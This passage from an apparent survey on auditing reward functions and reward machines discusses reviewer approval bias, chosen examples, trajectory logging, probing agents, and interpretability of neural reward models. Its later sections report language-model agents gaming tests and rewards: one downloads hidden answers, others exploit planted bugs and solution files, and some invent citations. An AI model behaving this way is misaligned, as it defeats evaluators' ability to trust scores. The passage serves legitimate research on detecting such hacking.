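None of these participants saw a state diagram or a specification that came from a reward. No study published by October 2026 appears to have planted faults in reward machines, learned or hand-written, and counted how many people find. The temporal logic results are therefore evidence by analogy, and it's unclear whether people would do better or worse with reward machines.

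A reward machine diagram has advantages over an LTL formula. To check a formula, a reader has to keep track of what has already happened, while the diagram has a named state for it. A reader can also follow a trace from the start state, one arrow at a time. The decision trees in the 2023 experiment lacked these advantages because they arranged conditions on whole plans and had no states that changed as a plan unfolded.

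On the other hand, reward machines contain numbers that add up over time, so someone who reads every arrow correctly can still misjudge the pickup loop. Learned machines may also contain spurious states, whereas Siu and colleagues' participants could take the rules they were shown as given.

Participants also had a precise definition of winning, so they did not have to remember what they wanted. This is a larger advantage over a designer who reviews a reward, since a designer like the one who forgot the plants has no such definition to consult. Even with the definition, participants often approved rules that allowed a loss.

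### What an approval is worth

Approval bias is especially harmful when a constraint is missing. The faulty coffee reward is given for the delivery the designer wanted, so a reader looking for a successful path finds one immediately. The path that shows the fault also ends in a delivery, and no arrow marks it as faulty. The bias is less likely to hide the pickup bonus, because the number 0.1 is printed on an arrow and a reader can ask why it is there.

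A calculation with invented rates shows how little an approval might mean. Suppose one reward in five lacks a constraint, and reviewers approve 90 percent of sound rewards and 70 percent of faulty ones. Among approved rewards, the share with a missing constraint is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 16 percent.

Approval lowers the chance that a reward is faulty only from 20 to 16 percent. Among rejected rewards, 43 percent are faulty. With reviewers like these, a team should investigate every rejection and put little weight on approvals. Adding reviewers would help less than if their judgements were independent, because people who share a bias tend to approve the same faulty rewards.

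### Choosing between specifications

Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of asking whether a single specification is valid. A reviewer who has to choose can't just approve whatever they are shown.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this idea with rewards. They recruited 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning and reused the hungry-and-thirsty game from Booth and colleagues' experiment, with rewards written by participants in that experiment. Each of the 11 people repeatedly chose between two rewards. A choice counted as correct if agents trained with the chosen reward did better at the real task.

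With only the two rewards and a set of ranked example episodes, participants chose correctly 65 percent of the time, and 55 percent of them did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". Three participants made no mistakes, so the task was possible. No one was asked to judge one reward at a time, so the study cannot show whether choosing between two helped. It does show that choosing between two short rewards can be hard even for people with relevant training.

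Accuracy rose to 93 percent when participants also saw a score for each reward, and to 95 percent with a chart of the rankings as well. The score measures how well the reward's ranking of the example episodes agrees with an expert's:

score = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

*P* is the number of pairs of episodes that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and *Y* is the number tied only in the expert's. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

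In the coffee robot example, whether such a score reveals the fault depends on which episodes the designer ranks. Suppose the designer ranks four episodes from best to worst as a clean delivery, standing still, endless tipping, and a delivery that tramples a plant. With 10 steps per leg, the faulty reward gives endless tipping 1.046, both deliveries 1.004 (if they take equally long) and standing still 0. The reward puts two pairs in the same order as the designer and three in the opposite order, and it ties the two deliveries. The score is −1/√30, or about −0.18, which is low enough to alert the designer. If the designer had ranked only the clean delivery and standing still, the score would have been a perfect 1.

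The choice of episodes therefore matters. Muslimani and colleagues recommend episodes with clearly different behaviour and took theirs from partly trained agents. In their game, scores from 12 episodes agreed closely with scores from 1,200. But a plant that agents rarely touch might not appear in any of the 12.

The researchers also produced the expert ranking from the game's true measure of success, not from a person's judgment, so the high accuracy shows that people can use a reliable score. A designer's own ranking could contain mistakes, which would carry over into the score.

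To reveal a missing constraint, the choice has to include a machine that contains it. A program could create such machines by changing the machine learned for the coffee task so that one event at a time leads to Failed from every state. If coffee or office led to Failed, the coffee could not be delivered, so the program can discard those versions. That leaves one version that forbids plants and one that forbids tipping. The designer would see each next to the original and say which is right. The missing arrow would then be visible as a difference between the two diagrams, so the designer wouldn't have to think of plants unprompted. The designer still needs the option to answer "neither", since both machines could share a fault.

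### Examples that a program selects

Siu and colleagues also suggest showing example executions next to a specification. Hurley and colleagues tested a variant in which people made their own examples, and found no significant benefit. They now suggest that a program could find edge cases and show them to the reviewer. These are behaviours that obey the specification but may violate the designer's intent.

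Some evidence supports letting a program pick the examples. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes an online study in which people judged whether an agent's behaviour had improved after feedback. Side-by-side demonstrations that highlighted an important contrast made their judgements more accurate and countered their default assumption that feedback always helps. That assumption resembles approval bias, although the participants judged behaviour, not a specification.

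In the coffee task, a program could start with the shortest successful trace, coffee then office, and insert one extra event anywhere before the delivery. This produces six different traces:

| Trace | Total reward, undiscounted |
|---|---|
| coffee, coffee, office | 1.1 |
| office, coffee, office | 1.1 |
| tip, coffee, office | 1.1 |
| plant, coffee, office | 1.1 |
| coffee, plant, office | 1.1 |
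| coffee, tip, office | 0.1 |

For each line, the designer would say whether the robot deserves the same reward as for a plain delivery. The two lines with a plant show the missing constraint. Exposing the tipping loop takes two extra events, because the loop first gives its reward twice in the sequence coffee, tip, coffee, office, for a total of 1.2. Allowing two extra events makes the list longer, so the program would have to put unusual totals at the top.

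These questions are easier than those in the STL experiments because each is about one trace rather than every possible plan. As with REMAP's questions, a designer who looks only at the outcome could still overlook the damage. A short video of each trace might prevent this, because the designer would see the broken plant instead of reading one word in a list of events.

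## Checking what the agent does as well as what the reward pays

Almost all the checks so far examine the reward. They can show that a coffee robot would get more reward for tipping out its coffee than for delivering it, but not that any robot does so, since a robot may never discover that behaviour. A robot with a faultless reward may also still crush plants because its training ended too early. Finding out what an agent has learned to do therefore requires checking its behaviour as well.

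*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) separates six aspects of behaviour to check, including whether the logs are intact and whether rules extracted from an agent match what it does. Establishing one of these does not establish the others.

### Following the agent through the machine

A reward machine can also help audit the agent's behaviour. As Parac and colleagues describe, an agent with a reward machine tracks its current machine state throughout the episode, so a program only has to save that state. The program can then count how often the agent follows each arrow and how much reward each arrow gives.

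In the 1,000-step coffee episode with 99 pickups and one delivery, the log would show that the pickup arrow supplies 91 percent of the undiscounted reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, notes that the reward rises when a model games it, so people can't detect the gaming from the reward alone. The guide recommends saving full trajectories with each component of the reward, or a sample of them if training produces too many. A sample could miss a rare loop, but the counts for each arrow are small enough to keep for every episode.

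A high count doesn't always indicate a fault, since some tasks are supposed to loop. The counts also miss harm that isn't recorded as an event. For example, if a robot has no plant detector, its log can be the same whether it crushes the plants or walks around them. Adding a detector makes the events differ, but the machine states stay the same because the faulty machine ignores plants. The designer should therefore log events as well as states, and also watch some raw video for things that no detector reports.

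*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the exploits available in a test of language-model agents from the exploits the agents use. In one task, agents had to group telecom records that belonged together. One agent worked out the groups from the data and another downloaded the hidden answers, but both received the full reward. Someone who examined only the task could have found that the answers were exposed, but could not have told which agent had used them.

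Their system does both audits. From the task files alone, it recovered 77 to 100 percent of the known exploit chains, depending on the benchmark. It also used records from the computer that ran the test, such as which files went into the scoring, to decide whether an agent had used an exploit. It reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 121 of those verdicts (96 percent) were right. A language model that saw the task, the agent's transcript and the score was right only 36 percent of the time. The transcript left out much of what happened on the host computer, just as an event log leaves out any event that has no detector.

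Automata learning can also summarise an agent's behaviour. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the actions and observations of a security-testing agent into categories, then learned automata whose arrows carry probabilities instead of rewards. One automaton, learned from 20 runs, showed that after finding the weakness it needed, the agent finished immediately in only 30 percent of cases. For the coffee robot's long episode, a similar automaton would show the robot tipping out its coffee 98 times out of 99. Together with the reward machine, this would confirm that the robot uses the loop.

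### Does a high score mean that the agent tracks the task?

Logs record an agent's actions, but an agent can act correctly for a while without having learned what the reward depends on. Allchin (2026) tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* with automata that the agents could not see.

Each episode is a string of symbols, and every symbol moves a hidden automaton to its next state. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it controls the current step, and how much time is left. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

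In the parity task, for example, the string must contain an even number of 1s. An agent that has kept count can secure the reward whenever it controls the last step, which happens half the time. In the other half it succeeds by luck half the time, so the best possible success rate is 75 percent. For any automaton, the best success rate from state *q* with *r* steps left is

*V*(*q*, *r*) = *p* × max over *a* of *V*(δ(*q*, *a*), *r* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × mean over *a* of *V*(δ(*q*, *a*), *r* − 1),

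where *p* is the probability that the agent controls a step and *a* is a symbol. *V*(*q*, 0) is 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by the best possible rate. On parity, random play succeeds half the time and so scores 0.67.

To measure whether an agent tracks the state, Allchin trains a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the automaton's state from the agent's internal activations. The probe's recovery is (*a* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), where *a* is its accuracy and *m* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. When Allchin trained the same type of network directly to report the state, it learned to do so almost perfectly, so low recovery does not mean the network was too small.

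Allchin then varied the training method, the amount of training and the automaton. A2C is a weaker training method than PPO. The last column gives *a* − *m*.

| Goal for the string | Training | Score | Probe accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s | A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Even number of 1s | PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Binary number divisible by 3 | A2C | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Binary number divisible by 3 | A2C, five times as long | 0.95 | 0.34 |
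| Valid product code (EAN) | PPO | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Ends in 1000 | PPO | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The agents in the last two rows both score badly, but for different reasons. The product-code agent does not appear to track the state. The other agent's activations contain the state, but that agent still chooses poorly. An auditor who saw only the scores could not tell these failures apart.

The automaton's structure can help predict poor recovery before training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state, so two different states stay different after the same input. In parity, for example, a single random symbol later in the string makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward carries little information about an earlier choice. Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five agents on each. Average recovery was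 below 0.5, which Allchin counts as a failure, for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and for 20 of the other 50.

Allchin's counts can be rearranged to show what a score indicates, with 0.85 as the threshold for a high score:

| | State recovered | State not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 26 | 2 |
| Low score | 21 | 104 |

Of the 28 automata with high scores, 26 also had high recovery, so a high score was good evidence, though not proof, that agents tracked the state. A low score was less informative about the cause, since agents had learned the state in 21 of the 125 low-scoring cases. These proportions would change with a different mix of automata, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata of a kind that rarely arises at random.

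Reward machines for everyday tasks may avoid the worst of this problem. The coffee machine is not a permutation automaton, because "coffee" leads from both No coffee and Carrying coffee to Carrying coffee. An agent that is given its machine state as an input also does not have to infer it.

Even a successful probe would not show that an agent uses the state. In one task, Allchin edited the activations that encode the state and checked whether the agent's choice changed as predicted. Across five training runs, the choice changed as predicted in 4 to 47 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 percent for random edits of the same size. An agent can also track the state and still not behave as the designer wanted. For example, the coffee robot has to track whether its cup is full to exploit the tipping loop.

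### Planting exploits in text games

Allchin could measure what agents had learned because the correct automaton was known in advance. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to reward hacking in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They plant exploits in games so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a person or a language model judging the agent's behaviour.

Their software adds a simulated file system to 21 text games and leaves the games' rewards unchanged. It plants four kinds of exploit:

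- a hidden file with the solution;
- a bug in the game's source code, which the agent can read;
- a file with the opponent's private instructions;
- a file that lets the agent insert text into what the opponent sees.

In the word game Wordle, for instance, the bug makes the game accept a guess that is too short and fill in the missing letters from the secret word.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 language models in five runs of three consecutive games per environment. On average, models used an exploit in 17.2 percent of runs. The rate was 34.8 percent for bugs, 17.5 percent for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7 percent for solution files and 3.8 percent for inserting text. Averages for individual models ranged from 8.5 to 28.5 percent.

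Models generally hacked more when the games were harder and less when the solution was harder to find. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but did not eliminate them. In runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again, so the later hacks were probably not accidents. A single flag is weaker evidence because the program flags any reading of the solution file, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open it out of curiosity.

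*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to command-line tasks, but it only detects planted exploits, and some exploits cannot be planted. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a model can invent a reference whenever someone asks it to support a claim, so there is nothing to plant in the environment.

### Using planted faults to test auditors

These experiments test agents, but planted faults could also test the people who audit rewards. There is a precedent in work on neural rewards: *Diff Mining* (2026) reprints 52 reward-model biases from a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, such as a preference for class names that begin with C in the programming language C++. For reward machines, an experiment could work as follows:

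1. Researchers write 20 small rewards and plant one fault in half of them, such as a repeatable bonus or a missing prohibition.
2. They learn a machine from each reward and use the comparison search from the office-task section to check whether it contains the fault.
3. Every auditor gets a description of the tasks. One group also gets the learned machines, another the raw reward code and another only traces with their rewards.
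4. Auditors say whether each reward is faulty and, if so, give a sequence of events that shows the fault. A program runs that sequence on the reward code.

The sound rewards are needed because people tend to approve specifications, and a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Running the sequences is safer than having a language model mark the answers. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language-model judge was wrong on 30 of the 61 claims of successful repair that researchers could check by running the code.

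Each format has a different weakness. The code includes everything, even a bonus for the hundredth pickup, but auditors have to work out what sequences it allows. The machine shows the tipping loop in two arrows, but it may also contain spurious states. Traces show exactly what happened, including crushed plants, but only in recorded episodes. If step 2 finds that a machine lacks the planted fault, the researchers should count this as a failure of the learner, not of the auditor.

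The description also affects what the experiment measures. If it says that plants must survive, auditors only have to compare the reward with a stated rule. Otherwise, they have to think of the plants unprompted, as a forgetful designer would have to. Both versions would be useful.

The experiment would need about 93 independent judgements of faulty rewards per group to distinguish a detection rate of 70 percent from one of 50 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. If each auditor judged ten faulty rewards, that would require at least ten people per group, and probably several times as many because one person's judgements are not independent.

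### Saliency maps and later audits of neural rewards

When a neural network computes the reward, there may be no short code or small machine to read. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried to audit such networks with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. They examined rewards because a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it, and because a failing agent's behaviour alone does not show whether the reward or the training was at fault.

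In their first test, an agent moved through a grid to a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward compared the images before and after a move and gave 1 if the agent had just covered the goal. The network had learned to imitate this reward from examples, but the saliency map showed that it relied mainly on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that its output depended only on whether a goal was visible, and tested this with artificial images. The network gave a reward close to 1 when the grid had no goal, and almost 0 when there were two goals, even if the agent had reached one of them.

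The network had learned the wrong rule, but agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. The network would have failed badly if the grid had contained an object that removed the goals, because agents would have earned reward for reaching that object.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the saliency map highlighted the score display. The network could predict the reward from changes in the score. When the display was removed, the network's output became noisy, but agents could still learn from that output, with an average return of 540 compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward. Saliency maps therefore helped show what the network relied on, but not whether this would harm behaviour. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could create a false sense of security, since they do not always reveal a fault.

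Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, addressed part of this problem by searching for the potential-based shaping that makes a reward simplest and displaying the result. Such shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The method recovered the original goal from rewards they had deliberately obscured with shaping. Rewards that networks had learned from demonstrations or preferences still looked noisy, probably because the networks contained real errors.

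The method should suit reward machines, since a four-state machine has only four potentials to choose. It could remove the alarming rewards of 0.9 and 1.0 for broken decorations in the shaped coffee task. It would not remove the advantage of the tipping loop, because shaping changes the values of looping and delivering from the same state by the same amount.

Later audits examined reward models, the networks that score language models' answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scores every possible one-token answer to a question, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a model whose scores can be traced to a small number of readable features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) analyzes 50 pairs of answers and identifies six possible hacking strategies, including needless elaboration and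 prestigious-sounding language. Further training based on these findings made three reward models more resistant to such strategies. Auditors can use these methods to find and reduce some faults in a neural reward, but the methods do not show that no others remain.

### What each kind of reward lets an auditor check

A small machine can be checked much more completely than a reward model that scores text. If events occur one at a time, the coffee robot's reward before delivery depends on eight combinations of state and event, and these determine the reward for sequences of any length. One of the reward models above has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Scoring every one-token answer is feasible, but there are about 66 billion two-token answers, and most real answers are far longer.

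| What to check | Compact reward machine | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden paths that earn reward | a program can search all of them | auditors test selected inputs |
| Loops that earn more than finishing | cycle test, using step counts | auditors usually have to train or search for an agent |
| Cues that nobody named as events | not visible in the machine | saliency maps or altered inputs may reveal them |

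The last row lists an advantage of neural rewards, because their input is the whole image or text. Auditing Seaquest with a machine whose only event is "point scored" would not reveal whether the detector relies on the submarine or on the score display.

For a robot with a camera, the labelling function may be a neural network. An auditor could then test the detectors with saliency maps and altered images, and search the automaton exhaustively. If the coffee detector responds to a light on the coffee machine instead of a full cup, the robot might earn its pickup bonus without taking any coffee. Covering the light in a test image could reveal this, but the automaton's diagram would look the same as with a working detector.
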